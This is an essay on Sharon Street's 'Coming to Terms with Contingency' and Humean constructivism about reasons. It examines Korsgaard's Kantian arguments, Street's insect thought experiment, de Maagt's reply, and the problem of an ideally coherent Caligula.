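# Sharon Street's "Coming to Terms with Contingency" and Humean constructivism about reasons

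## Three views of where reasons come from

The philosopher Sharon Street published "Coming to Terms with Contingency" in 2012 in *Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, a collection edited by James Lenman and Yonatan Shemmer for Oxford University Press. The essay is about normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of doing something, as opposed to causes that merely lead someone to do it. For example, a grudge may cause a man to vote against a proposal without counting in favour of doing so.

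Street holds that what a person has reason to do ultimately depends on what that person happens to value. Since people get their values from evolution, upbringing and accident, they could have had different ones. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency", Street considers the worry that morality's hold on a person is therefore a matter of luck. She answers, roughly, that its hold is contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise, but that this is no reason to give morality up. Laurence (2013), in a review of *Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, describes the essay's picture of morality as "contingent but no less dear for that".

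### Realism and two kinds of constructivism

Philosophers often sort theories of value with a question adapted from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do people value things because the things are valuable, or are things valuable because people value them?

Normative realists think that value comes first. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value and reasons hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Street uses Hitler as an example. Everyone agrees that his depravity depended partly on his attitudes, since a Hitler who valued peace and human rights would not have been depraved. The realist adds that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever anyone, including Hitler, thinks about it or would think on reflection. Much of realism's attraction is that it lets us say that a man whose values all fit together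 around genocide is wrong about what matters, without first checking whether any of his other values condemns him.

Metaethical constructivists hold that "[t]hings are valuable ultimately because we value them", as Street writes in the 2012 essay (quoted in Greif 2025, *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*). On their view, a claim about an agent's reasons is true when it follows from the agent's practical standpoint together with the non-normative facts. The practical standpoint is the point of view of someone who already values some things and takes some considerations to be reasons. Some constructivists come to this view because they distrust the realist's metaphysics, but according to Laurence, constructivists mainly object that realism cannot explain why norms have authority over the people they bind. If a truth about what I ought to do has no connection with anything I care about,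 it is hard to see why I should be bound by it.

Constructivists then disagree about how much follows from simply having a standpoint. Kantian constructivists say that certain values, including moral ones, follow from the standpoint of any agent. Christine Korsgaard, the best known of these, argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity. Someone who accepts this can tell the tyrant that he has reason to stop without positing normative facts beyond valuers and their valuing. On the Kantian view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes it, moral obligations bind every rational being because they come from our nature as rational agents and not from our interests or desires. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, says this falls short of objectivity but is a very strong form of intersubjectivity,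 because the moral judgments are true relative to every possible point of view.

Humean constructivists such as Street deny that any moral values follow from every standpoint. They think an agent's reasons depend on the values the agent starts with. Street attributes similarities in people's reasons to similar starting points and circumstances, or "a shared human nature", as Guardo quotes her. Kantians can claim some of the view's attractions too. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, a paper critical of Street, lists the attractions fairly: the constructivist posits no mind-independent normative facts, works with familiar states such as judgments and attitudes, and can readily explain why awareness of a reason moves people, since the reason arises from their own judgments. The Humean view is also more modest, because it does not have to derive morality from the bare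 idea of an agent, which Humeans think nobody has managed to do.

Street's own argument against realism is evolutionary. In the 2006 paper, she argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value, so a realist must explain how that influence relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, our values could match those truths only by an astonishing coincidence. If the realist says instead that our ancestors thrived because they grasped the truths, Street has a simpler and better explanation, which is that creatures who thought it worthwhile to pursue their own and their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not they were right.

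One serious critic, Berker (2014), replies in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that the argument threatens Street's own view as much as her opponents'. Berker also says that its troubling part is the old problem of how to justify relying on our most basic faculties without using them, and that evolution adds little to this problem. Street presents the 2012 essay as a "strictly intramural debate" between constructivists, who have already given up realism, so the essay does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

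### How a reason follows from a standpoint

Street had set out her definition four years earlier, in "Constructivism about Reasons". On this definition, a consideration X is a reason for an agent A to do Y when, and because, the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons. Greif compares this to a procedure that takes the agent's values and the non-normative facts as inputs and gives the agent's reasons as outputs. People have these reasons whether or not anyone carries out the procedure.

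Street uses an example to explain how a reason can follow from a point of view. A woman says she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, meaning reason enough to settle the matter. She knows that she can only get there by plane, but says she has no reason whatever to board one. Street argues that if the woman really holds all this together in full awareness, she does not judge that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, rather than judging that she does and making a mistake about her reasons. Street compares her to a "parent" who has no children, and so isn't a parent at all, even a bad one. Seeing some reason to take the necessary means is part of what it is to judge that one has conclusive reason to pursue the end.

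Street calls a connection of this sort constitutive, meaning that it is part of what valuing is. If she started instead from a rule such as "people ought to be coherent", she would be relying on a reason that no standpoint had produced, which would commit her to realism. She argues that starting from a truth about what valuing is avoids this problem.

Suppose the woman has not noticed that a plane is the only way. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, explains how Street gets from the first case to this one. By her own lights the traveller still has a reason to board, because her judgment about Rome sets the standard and, given the facts about transport, only boarding a plane meets it. The judgment that she has this reason therefore withstands scrutiny from her standpoint. So she has the reason by the constructivist definition, although she has never thought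 of it.

The handout also contains an objection to the last step. If Anna judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, the same reasoning shows that, by Anna's lights, Ben has a reason to board a plane. It does not show that Ben actually has one, since Anna may be wrong about Ben. So something must explain why a person's standpoint determines her own reasons but not anybody else's, and facts about what valuing involves do not explain it. This objection seems right, and it means that Street cannot derive constructivism from the concept of valuing alone. She also needs to show that nothing outside an agent's standpoint could determine that agent's reasons, which was the purpose of her case against realism.

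Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, raise a different difficulty, about what exactly follows from a person's aims and beliefs. They use Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else and would do it better with a calculator. Ann deliberates about grass and calculators, and ends with an intention to buy a calculator rather than a statement about herself, such as "Ann has reason to buy a calculator". They therefore propose that "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true when the intention follows from her aims and beliefs taken together. This changes the wording of Street's account more than its spirit, since what Ann ought to do still depends on what she cares about.

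### Being wrong about one's own reasons

The traveller who overlooks the plane makes a small mistake about her reasons. In a harder case, two values conflict. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the chili contains peanuts.

If conclusive reason for an end always gave conclusive reason for the necessary means, Beth would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it, which is a contradiction. Street's rule is that the judgment that is more deeply Beth's own prevails. Depth depends on how strongly she holds the judgment and how close it is to the centre of her web of values. For almost anyone, living a long life supports and is supported by many other things they value, while eating a bowl of chili is not. So Beth has conclusive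 reason not to eat, and she is mistaken by her own standards when she sincerely thinks otherwise. If this chili mattered more to someone than the rest of her life, she would have conclusive reason to eat it.

Critics have attacked this rule more than any other part of the account. Greif asks whether it is really part of what valuing is. Suppose Joe cares more about his long-term health than about the pleasure of smoking, but reasons from the pleasure and smokes anyway. Greif says that Joe is valuing badly but is still valuing, so the priority of stronger values cannot be constitutive of valuing in the way that the requirement in the Rome case was. Street answers that the question concerns Beth's reasons, and that we should in an important sense identify Beth with her strongest and most central values. *Applications in Metaethics* makes the obvious reply that this ties a person's reasons to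 who she most deeply is, which is a substantive claim about reasons, however plausible.

The rule cannot be applied to some other conflicts. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a café customer who judges, weakly and about equally, both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. On Street's account, such flatly opposed "judgments" cancel each other as judgments, so the customer seems to have no reason to choose either dish. It would be more natural to say that she has some reason to choose each. Such cases are odd, and a constructivist could perhaps accept them. The worry about Joe is more serious, because it bears on whether Street can do without assumptions about reasons that don't come from any standpoint.

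Under Humean constructivism, there is a limit to the mistakes anyone can make. Greif retells Street's thought experiment about two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Each comes upon a poisonous plant. The first has reason to leave the plant alone, whether or not it knows about the poison, and the second has reason to eat it. Neither organism is mistaken in its starting value, because it has no other value by which to judge that one wrong.

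### Valuing and wanting

The discussion so far has relied mainly on the notion of "valuing". Street means something different by this than many philosophers mean by "desire", since merely wanting something does not count as valuing it. The second section of her 2012 essay is about the attitude of valuing, which covers a family of states in which someone takes something to be good, called for or a reason.

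An example from her earlier article, reported in the Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), shows the difference between valuing and desiring. Doctors tell a man with a diseased leg that he will die unless they amputate. If he values his life, and the operation doesn't conflict with anything he values more, he has reason to have it. He cannot knowingly judge that he has conclusive reason to stay alive and no reason to let them operate. But there is nothing odd about him wanting both to live and to keep the leg while fully aware that he cannot have both. Street needs valuing because nothing would follow from such desires alone about what the man has reason to do, and he could not be wrong about it.

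Street's contrast between valuing and desiring is less secure than it looks. The blog's author points out that Street uses "desire" to mean something close to a passing conscious whim. On a richer account of desire, such as Michael Smith's in *The Moral Problem*, desires come near to what she calls valuing, and the gap mostly closes. Carla Bagnoli, a defender of Kantian constructivism, makes a related complaint about how Street separates her view from expressivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes and do not describe facts. Street thinks that avoiding the language of desire is enough, but expressivists need not build on desires either. Both complaints are about labels, though. Whatever we call the states in question, Street's account requires them to have built-in standards by which an agent can fail on her own terms.

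### The contingency objection

Suppose a woman goes into a river to save a stranger's child and thinks that she had to. On the Humean view, she was right if saving the child follows from what she most deeply values. But she did not acquire her deepest values for a reason, since on this view she had no reasons before she valued anything.

Natural selection and her upbringing gave her those values, and Street stresses how different they might have been. Had human beings evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the circumstances called for killing another male's offspring, and women might not have held it against them. Reflection could not have corrected this. Street argues that we reflect on our values by testing some of them against others, so people who began with a lion's values would have had only those to test with. In the 2012 essay, she accepts that if her view is correct,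 morality does not follow from pure practical reason, and "we must conceive of our relationship with morality as more contingent than that".

An opponent will say that this gives up an essential part of morality. People ordinarily think that a cruel man has reason to stop, whatever he cares about. On the Humean view, a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torture has reason to torture, and a passer-by who does not care about strangers may have no reason to save the child, even if he would lose nothing by doing so. Bagnoli argues that a purely formal Humean view cannot make sense of ethical judgments that are supposed to have universal authority, and the judgment that the cruel man has reason to stop is one of these.

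The objection is strongest when the rescuer learns all this on the riverbank and raises it about her own values before she goes in. Her reason to risk her life rests on values she acquired by luck. When she acquired them, no reason favoured them over their opposites, and with different luck she would have had equally good reason to walk on. She can fairly ask why she should risk death for a value when all that ultimately supports it is that it is hers. Any answer the Humean gives her must appeal to the same set of values she is questioning.

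## Does being an agent commit anyone to moral values?

If Kantian constructivists are right, the rescuer on the riverbank has a better answer. She would have some of her values simply because she acts for reasons, so bad luck could not have left her without them. Street therefore has to show that the Kantians are wrong before she can ask how much contingency matters.

Humean constructivism is mainly a denial that agency commits anyone to moral values. Street writes that "the obvious way, and perhaps the only way" to defend it is to examine the best attempts to derive such values from agency and show why they fail (p. 45). A direct proof would have to rule out every possible derivation, including those nobody has thought of yet, so her defence remains open to a better Kantian argument. She could go further by describing a coherent and well-informed agent who lacks a certain value, which would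 show that no argument can derive that value from agency. She tries to do this with a species of intelligent insects.

### Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity

Street's main target is an argument from Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Korsgaard starts from what it is like to deliberate. A person may have a strong desire to do something, but she can step back from the desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. As long as she is reflecting, the desire alone cannot settle the matter. In outline, the argument then goes as follows:

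1. A human being can step back from her impulses, so she cannot act unless she takes something to be a reason.
2. Her reasons come from her practical identities, which are descriptions such as "mother", "doctor" or "citizen" under which she values herself.
3. So she cannot act unless she treats some practical identity as a source of reasons.
4. She could give up any particular identity of this kind, but she cannot do without all of them, because she is human, and human beings need reasons in order to act.
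5. So whenever she acts on a reason, she relies on her humanity as its ultimate source, and must value it.
6. She does act. So she must value her own humanity.

Korsgaard calls this a transcendental argument, meaning one that starts from something we cannot escape, such as acting, and works back to what makes it possible. She acknowledges that it shows at most that a person must value her *own* humanity. To show that a person must also value other people's humanity, she adds a separate argument that reasons are public and cannot belong to one person alone. Street discusses only the first argument because she thinks it already fails.

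The problem is in steps 4 and 5. Being a doctor might explain why a woman has reason to stay late at the hospital, and her concern for the sick might explain why she has reason to be a doctor. Korsgaard also asks why the woman should take anything at all to be a reason, and her answer is the value of humanity.

### Street's two objections

Street thinks this question has no answer. She compares it to asking whether the Empire State Building is taller, without saying taller than what (pp. 49–50). Similarly, a question about reasons can be answered only in terms of some set of values. The doctor can question any of her values in light of the others, but if she questions all of them at once, she has nothing left to judge by. As Laurence puts it, Korsgaard has "pushed the demand for reasons beyond the conditions of its intelligibility".

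A Kantian can reply that the question can be asked from the standpoint every agent occupies, whatever else she values. Street has a separate objection to the idea that anything follows from so bare a standpoint.

This objection concerns the sentence "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity". Street says that neither of its two readings helps the Kantian (p. 51). It may state a substantive normative truth, that every agent has reason to value her humanity whatever she cares about. But constructivists cannot assume such truths without becoming realists. Or it may state a conceptual truth, like "To be a parent, one needs to have children", which gives nobody a reason to have children. Likewise, someone who takes nothing to be a reason is not an agent, but she is not ignoring a reason to value things.

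One might object that Street herself relies on a conceptual truth in the case of the woman who must get to Rome, so she can't fault Korsgaard for relying on one. The best answer seems to be that the woman already values getting to Rome, and the conceptual truth only extends her reason from the end to the means. Korsgaard needs a conceptual truth to give people a value regardless of what they valued before.

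### The insects who value only their queen

Street imagines an alien species that lives much as ants do, in colonies with a queen, but whose workers are highly intelligent, reflective and consistent (pp. 53–54). A worker values many things, but she ultimately cares about the welfare of her queen and colony, and she thinks her own existence matters only slightly, as a means to it. The species has metaethicists, who accept constructivism. According to Laurence, they "consistently and joyously affirm that only their queen has value".

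The insect metaethicists do not seem to be making any mistake. They agree that things are valuable to a creature because she values them, but a creature can value things without valuing herself. Korsgaard argues that because a person's valuing is the source of her reasons, she must value herself as that source. The insects can accept the premise and reject the conclusion.

A Kantian could answer that a worker does value her own rational nature, because she treats her own considered judgment as settling what to do. But if that is all valuing one's humanity means, it gives the worker no reason even to stay alive when her death would help the queen, let alone to care about strangers. If valuing one's humanity means something more, the insects don't do it, and the Kantian still has to show where they go wrong. Street has not proved that the insects contain no hidden incoherence, but I think the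 burden of proof is on whoever says they do.

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues similarly that an animal necessarily takes its own good as the end of its actions, and so takes itself to be an end in itself. *Qu'est-ce qu'un constructiviste peut dire sur la question animale*, an article on what constructivists can say about animals, uses Street's insects against this argument too. A worker seeks some things and avoids others, as any animal does, but her own good matters to her only for the sake of the queen and colony.

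Street's objection about the word "must" resembles a better-known one that David Enoch, a realist, made in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Enoch imagines a sceptic who grants that nobody counts as an agent without certain aims, but asks why he should be an agent. The sceptic would be content to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks those aims. Enoch accepts that people cannot stop being agents. But someone who cannot leave a game can still play it under protest, and Enoch thinks that agents, like that player, would need a reason to take the aims as their own.

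Street thinks nobody needs a prior reason to be an agent. She could not demand one without undermining her own view, since she also holds that reasons arise from the standpoint of agents. If Enoch's sceptic sets aside everything he values and asks why he should be an agent, his question is like asking whether the Empire State Building is taller, without saying than what. Street denies only that being an agent gives anyone a reason to value humanity.

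### Reasons that come with having any end at all

Sem de Maagt defended the Kantians in a 2019 reply to Street. He argues that her two readings of "you must value your humanity" leave out a possibility that her own account commits her to.

Street accepts the instrumental principle: whoever has an end has reason either to take the necessary means to it or to give up the end. If someone wants a drink and there is only water, he has reason to drink the water or give up on having a drink. This reason depends on an end that he might not have had. But de Maagt points out that some means, such as being alive, are necessary for pursuing any end. People need to be alive to play chess, study philosophy or start a family, and even someone who intends to kill himself must be alive to do it. So every agent has a reason to be alive, whatever else he wants. De Maagt calls such reasons "categorical instrumental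 reasons" and takes the approach from the philosopher Alan Gewirth.

If Street rejects the instrumental principle, she can no longer explain why the traveller has a reason to board the plane. If she keeps it, she has to admit that some reasons bind every agent, even though nobody has assumed any truths that hold independently of agents.

De Maagt seems to be right about this, and it weakens Street's objection. A claim about what every agent must do can be normative without being realist. But a Humean can accept the reason de Maagt has found, because it comes from each agent's own ends and lasts only as long as those ends require. All agents may therefore need the same means without sharing any values. For example, the insect worker has reason to stay alive while she is useful to the queen. If the queen would be better off with her dead, the worker has this reason only until she has done what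 is needed to bring about her death.

De Maagt's argument gives a suicidal person a reason to live only long enough to carry out the plan, and he admits that this result is arguably trivial. The argument would yield more if there were other means that every agent needs, such as a certain amount of freedom. On a republican view, nobody is free while subject to another person's will, so agents might even need a civil order. De Maagt acknowledges that how much follows depends on what we mean by freedom and agency. It also matters whose freedom is in question, because a tyrant may need his own freedom while other people's freedom interferes with his aims.

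De Maagt also suggests adding Gewirth's argument that if being an agent is enough to commit someone to valuing the means of her own agency, she must value the means of every other agent's too. De Maagt says that each agent would then have a reason to respect or protect the lives of all the others, which is far from trivial.

But the moral conclusion depends almost entirely on the added argument. Suppose Anna's ends give her a reason to stay alive, and Ben's ends likewise give him a reason to stay alive. It does not follow that Ben's ends give *Anna* a reason to keep him alive. Workers from two hostile colonies could agree that each side has excellent reason to survive, and go on fighting. De Maagt's argument about means does not supply the missing step, and without that step he has not derived a moral value from agency.

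De Maagt states a more modest aim, to show that Kantian constructivism is a coherent project. He also complains that Street repeatedly calls it empty without arguing that it is. In an earlier article, she denied that "the rabbit of substantive reasons can be pulled out of a formalist hat". I think his complaint is fair. If her objection about "must" does not rule out all Kantian arguments in advance, her case rests on the insect example and on the failure of the derivations that Kantians have offered so far.

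### Between practical reason and personal values

Both sides in this debate trace an agent's reasons either to practical reason in general or to the agent's particular values. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, argues that some contingent features of people belong to neither category, because they shape how a person reasons without being things she values. One example is having a human body. Another is what social scientists call a schema, a set of concepts and habits of thought that people absorb from their society and that affects which options they consider. He compares schemas to grammar. English grammar could have been different, but it shapes what a speaker says in another way than her wish to ask for a cup of tea does.

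Suppose Igor grew up in a culture of honour and someone insults him. A constructivist would expect him to have a reason to challenge the man to a duel. Walden argues that Street's account does not clearly give him one. Igor values his honour, but a duel is not strictly necessary to preserve it. He might persuade everyone that duelling is foolish, or find an ingenious way to humiliate his opponent. But these are not live options for someone with Igor's schema, and of the options that remain, only a duel would preserve his honour.

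Street could reply that Igor has reason to fight if a duel is the best means by his own values, whether or not it is the only one. Walden thinks this would require Igor to have attitudes towards all kinds of outlandish alternatives he has never thought about, and that the schema explains his behaviour more simply.

This matters for morality because many people's schemas exclude theft from their options, so they do not consider whether to steal a stranger's wallet. On Walden's view, they therefore have no reason to steal it, whether or not they value property or fear punishment. Morality can thus have a firmer hold on people than it would if it depended only on their individual values. He admits that this hold is fragile, since professional burglars can train themselves out of the schema, and that moral schemas vary between communities. He also says that the two sides may see his view as "a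 modest expansion of the Humean program". That description seems right, because he does not claim that any moral value follows from every standpoint.

The view also faces an objection. Suppose a woman's upbringing has made it unthinkable for her to eat with people of another caste. If she has no reason to do what her schema excludes, she has no reason to eat with them, even if her own kindness would favour it. On Street's account, her kindness could count against the taboo. Walden thinks people can, with effort, question and change their schemas, but it is less clear what reason this woman would have to start.

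### A problem that all valuers share

In "Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss" (2016), Street herself later looked for a problem that everyone who values anything must face, and for an ethical answer to it. Shemmer (2016), in *Objectivity and Idolatry*, a reply published alongside her paper, describes her strategy as identifying a standpoint that people cannot be without, finding the most serious problem they face from it, and trying to show that objective moral rules are the best solution. If this strategy works, morality has authority over everyone, whatever their particular desires.

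Anything a person values may be destroyed or never come about. Street illustrates this problem with Kisa Gotami, a mother whose young son has died and who wants more than anything to bring him back. She cannot do so, and it would be undesirable for her to stop loving him or to withdraw from life. Street suggests mindfulness meditation, which involves paying attention to everything in one's field of awareness. She thinks this could lead Kisa to identify with a universal point of view that is not vulnerable to loss, and that anyone who takes up this point of view already occupies the ethical standpoint. The paper is mostly about the problem, and Street leaves the details of the solution for later work.

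This strategy resembles Korsgaard's, but it starts from the situation of creatures who can lose what they love. The strategy might even apply to the insects, because a worker can lose her queen. But a worker might think that she owes it to her queen to grieve, and that using meditation to end her grief would be disloyal. It is hard to see how Street could show that this worker has a reason to meditate.

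Shemmer argues that Street uses "loss" in two senses. If it means any gap between how the world is and how someone thinks it should be, everyone's biggest problem may well be a loss, but meditation is often not the best solution. A victim of political persecution may do better to emigrate. If "loss" means only something that nobody can repair, such as the death of a child, meditation may be the best response, but many people's biggest problem is something else. This objection seems strong, because Street needs one problem that is everyone's biggest and is best solved by taking up the ethical standpoint.

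Shemmer also doubts that Kisa's loss is still a problem if the solution works. From the universal point of view, she has no special attachment to her son, so his death is no worse for her than anyone else's. If he had died through a grave injustice, she would have to conclude that it had not really harmed her personally, which is a strange thing to learn from an ethical standpoint.

The proposal also fits badly with Street's earlier discussion of Beth and the chili, where she identified a person with her strongest and most central values. Kisa's love for her son is surely one of these values, but Street now says that Kisa is "not ultimately the same as these loves". If so, it is unclear what remains in Kisa's standpoint to give her any reasons, including ethical ones.

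## Are reasons that rest on contingent values good enough?

If the Kantian arguments fail, the rescuer on the riverbank can draw reasons only from the values she happens to have, and she still wants to know whether those values are worth dying for. Street denies that the contingency of morality gives her, or anyone else who cares about morality, a reason to care about it less.

### Street's answer to the rescuer

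Street's answer relies on her claim that a question about reasons makes sense only in terms of some set of values. Put together with the rest of her view, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether a value is "good enough" to act on is itself a question about reasons, so the rescuer can answer it only by using some of her values.
2. By those values, the fact that she could have had different ones counts against saving the child only if she also thinks that nobody should make sacrifices for values acquired by luck.
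3. Most people think nothing of the kind.
4. If she sets all her values aside and tries to judge them from nowhere, she has no reason to save the child, but no reason to walk on either.
5. So contingency alone gives her no reason to walk on.

The third step is plausible because people already accept that other things they care about depend on luck. A father may know that if he had taken another job, he would have met another woman and loved other children, but he does not conclude that his daughter's illness matters less. Some people may believe that only values nobody could lack are worth a sacrifice. By Street's own account, they have some reason to care less about morality once they learn that it is contingent. But their demand is itself a contingent value, so it does not meet the standard it sets.

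The rescuer's reasons do not depend on her mood. Julia Driver, who defends a different Humean view in her chapter of Kirchin (2017), *Reading Parfit*, agrees with Street that a person can have reason to keep a promise even when part of her doesn't want to. Likewise, fear of the water does not cancel the rescuer's reason to go in. But if she stopped valuing strangers' lives, and nothing else she valued supported saving them, her reason would disappear. Street's answer will disappoint anyone who hoped philosophy could show that she would still have a reason to save them.

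Laurence sees a similarity between this view and Philippa Foot's. In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Foot compared morality with etiquette, whose rules apply even to a man who doesn't care about them, though it doesn't follow that he has any reason to obey. Foot thought the same of moral rules, so a man who rejects them may be a villain without being inconsistent. She suggested that people who care about justice could think of themselves as volunteers in its cause. Her later book *Natural Goodness* (2001) moved away from this view and tied the standards for human action to the kind of life human beings lead. By those standards, something is wrong with a person who cares about nobody, whatever he values, but Street has no such standards to appeal to.

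### Would necessity help?

A Kantian or a realist may say that the rescuer would be better off with a reason that had to exist, but Driver doubts this. If only one world were possible, every truth would be necessary, including "pain is bad", but we would still want to know why pain is bad. Driver also imagines Bob, who gives up beef after thinking that he could have been a cow. Bob then reads some metaphysics and becomes convinced that he could not have been anything but human. It would be odd for him to decide that the suffering of cows doesn't matter after all. Similarly, if the rescuer learned that she could not have had other values, she could still ask why she should risk her life for the ones she has.

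This argument works well against anyone who appeals to necessity alone, but less well against Korsgaard, who claims that the rescuer cannot reject the value of humanity without undermining all her reasons. If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would answer the rescuer's question.

### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard devised the hardest case for the Humean: an ideally coherent Caligula who, as Greif describes him, wants to inflict as much pain on others as possible. Caligula has his facts right and his values fit together, so nothing he cares about counts against torture, and on Street's view he has most reason to torture.

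The realist Derek Parfit holds that Caligula has no reason to harm anyone, whatever he values. This verdict is intuitive and is among the best evidence for realism, but it offers Caligula nothing that he could recognise as a reason. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a more general doubt: knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do would not settle what to do. Caligula could agree that he ought, in Parfit's sense, to stop harming people, and still carry on. A realist will reply that what is wrong with Caligula is precisely that he ignores a reason.

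Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses agents who have repellent or bizarre values but make no mistake about the facts, logic or the means to their ends. She calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. The title refers to Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is plainly irrational.

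Street asks us to imagine the man in detail. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post critical of her paper, she considers two versions of him. The first loses his indifference at midnight when Tuesday begins and bitterly regrets scheduling the operation, almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday. The second, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent all day. She supposes that he goes through a weekly cycle, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, and that on Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a monk on hot coals. Indy hardly seems to suffer then, so his preference no longer looks irrational.

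The post's objection is that Indy's pain is not the same on Tuesdays as on other days. Locked in a dungeon, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. The post uses a thought experiment to remove this difference. Indy must choose between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. He can have intense suffering on Tuesday, while the machine convinces him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

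Street's best reply is probably that a man who chooses Tuesday does have reason to, and that his values are now so unlike ours that we should not trust our sense of what is irrational. This reply is less satisfying than her treatment of Indy, because imagining the man more vividly no longer makes his choice seem sensible. So her method makes some eccentrics look less irrational, but with others the Humean has to accept a counterintuitive verdict.

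Caligula is one of the others. It helps a little that any human tyrant cares about many things besides cruelty, such as his safety and his reputation, and so may well have reason to stop. The ideally coherent Caligula resembles one of Street's insects more than a Roman emperor. But his victims suffer as anyone would, whatever his psychology.

### What we can still say and do about him

According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of Street's reply is that we should set aside certain linguistic intuitions. "Caligula should not torture people" can mean that morality forbids it, or that his own reasons, taken together, count against it. If we separate moral reasons from reasons overall, we can say that torture is wrong whoever does it, and deny only that Caligula has reason to care. Street can then reject Greif's inference that if Caligula has most reason to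 torture, his conduct would be *right*.

The rest of us don't have to put up with him either. His prisoners have reason to escape and his subjects have reason to overthrow him, because their reasons depend on their own values. They can detest him and lock him up without first convincing him that he has made a mistake.

It is less clear that Humean constructivists can blame Caligula, since blaming someone often seems to imply that he had reason to act differently. Driver borrows Hume's distinction between appraising a person's character and holding that person accountable. We could then judge that Caligula is vicious, even if we could not hold him accountable as we would a neighbour.

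Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a view close to Street's but is more confident about blame than Street is. A man who abuses his children violates moral and legal norms, and others will think him blameworthy whether or not he accepts those norms. Maclure compares values to money and soccer tournaments, which exist only because of what people believe and do. The comparison explains how a contingent norm can apply to someone who rejects it, but it doesn't show that he has a reason to comply. Widespread acceptance doesn't make a norm good either, since norms that permitted slavery lasted for centuries.

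### Reasons for all social beings

Driver thinks a Humean can say more against Caligula. She agrees that reasons depend on contingent facts, but denies that this makes them arbitrary. If Chloe chooses vanilla ice cream because she likes it, her choice depends on a contingent fact about her, but she still has a good reason for it. On Driver's account, moral reasons depend on our nature as social beings, which is much more widely shared than a taste for vanilla.

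Driver's account starts from Hume's observation that people sympathise most with those near to them, and could hardly discuss one another's characters if each spoke only from his own position. They therefore correct their responses by taking up what Hume calls the general point of view, which leaves out individual quirks. On this account, someone with no desire to give to Oxfam may still have a reason to give, because reasons depend on how things look from the general point of view. Driver concludes that Caligula has no reason to harm people. His desire to do so could not survive reflection from that point of view, because sympathetic creatures who take it up disapprove of killing for fun.

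It is hard to explain why the general point of view should give Caligula reasons. He may need shared standards to talk to other people, but he could learn to apply the word "cruel" as they do and use it to pick out what he enjoys. Driver admits that her account does not cover rational beings who are not social, and that extreme psychopaths may have no capacity for sympathy. So her verdict seems to hold only for a Caligula who has some sympathy to correct. She compares her view to compatibilism about free will, which does not give people everything they wanted but may give them all they can reasonably expect.

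Bagnoli thinks that Street cannot make sense of moral judgments that claim authority over everyone. She argues that versions of constructivism like Driver's recognise this claim to authority but do not fully justify it. Driver's version also risks circularity, because it builds concern for others into its starting point. Driver hopes to avoid this by describing the starting point in purely naturalistic terms, but Bagnoli suspects that this makes the problem worse.

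Street's best reply is that she can explain these judgments without justifying everything people mean by them. When people say that nobody may torture, they apply a standard they care about to everyone, including those who don't care about it. If they also mean that every torturer has reason to stop, they are mistaken. This is a drawback of her view, because many people probably do mean that. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, suspects that people want definite answers to moral questions more than universal ones, but concedes that the evidence is inconclusive. Bagnoli may be right that a Humean cannot justify the claim to universal authority, but it does not follow that anyone else can.

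### Why should my own values settle my reasons?

Street's answer to the rescuer assumes that a person's own values determine her reasons. Selim Berker's handout *Applications in Metaethics* treats this as a substantive normative assumption, since Anna's judgments about Ben gave Ben no reason to board a plane. The same parallel raises a difficulty in Caligula's case. Suppose he judges that his guards have conclusive reason to amuse him, and that they can do so only by burning down the city. It does not follow that they have a reason to burn it. Yet the same reasoning, applied to Caligula's judgments about himself, leads from the fact that he values pain to the conclusion that he has a reason to torture.

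Street denies that she relies on any such assumption and says she is only describing what valuing is, using intuitions about "what is and isn't recognizably a case of valuing". This does not seem to answer Berker, because in his parallel he grants everything she says about valuing. She could instead admit the assumption and say that it is true from our standpoint, since most of us think that people's own values bear on their reasons in a special way. But then the authority of a person's standpoint would itself rest on contingent attitudes. That would be consistent with the rest of her view, but she would have to give up the claim that her theory is purely descriptive.

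### Weak commitments and changed values

Michael Bratman raises another problem in his chapter in the same volume as Street's essay. According to Laurence, the problem arises because people hold their values with different degrees of commitment and identification. The rescuer might be devoted to her own children, have a mild concern for strangers, and admire courage without thinking of it as part of who she is. Street needs some way to determine from this mixture what the rescuer has reason to do at the river.

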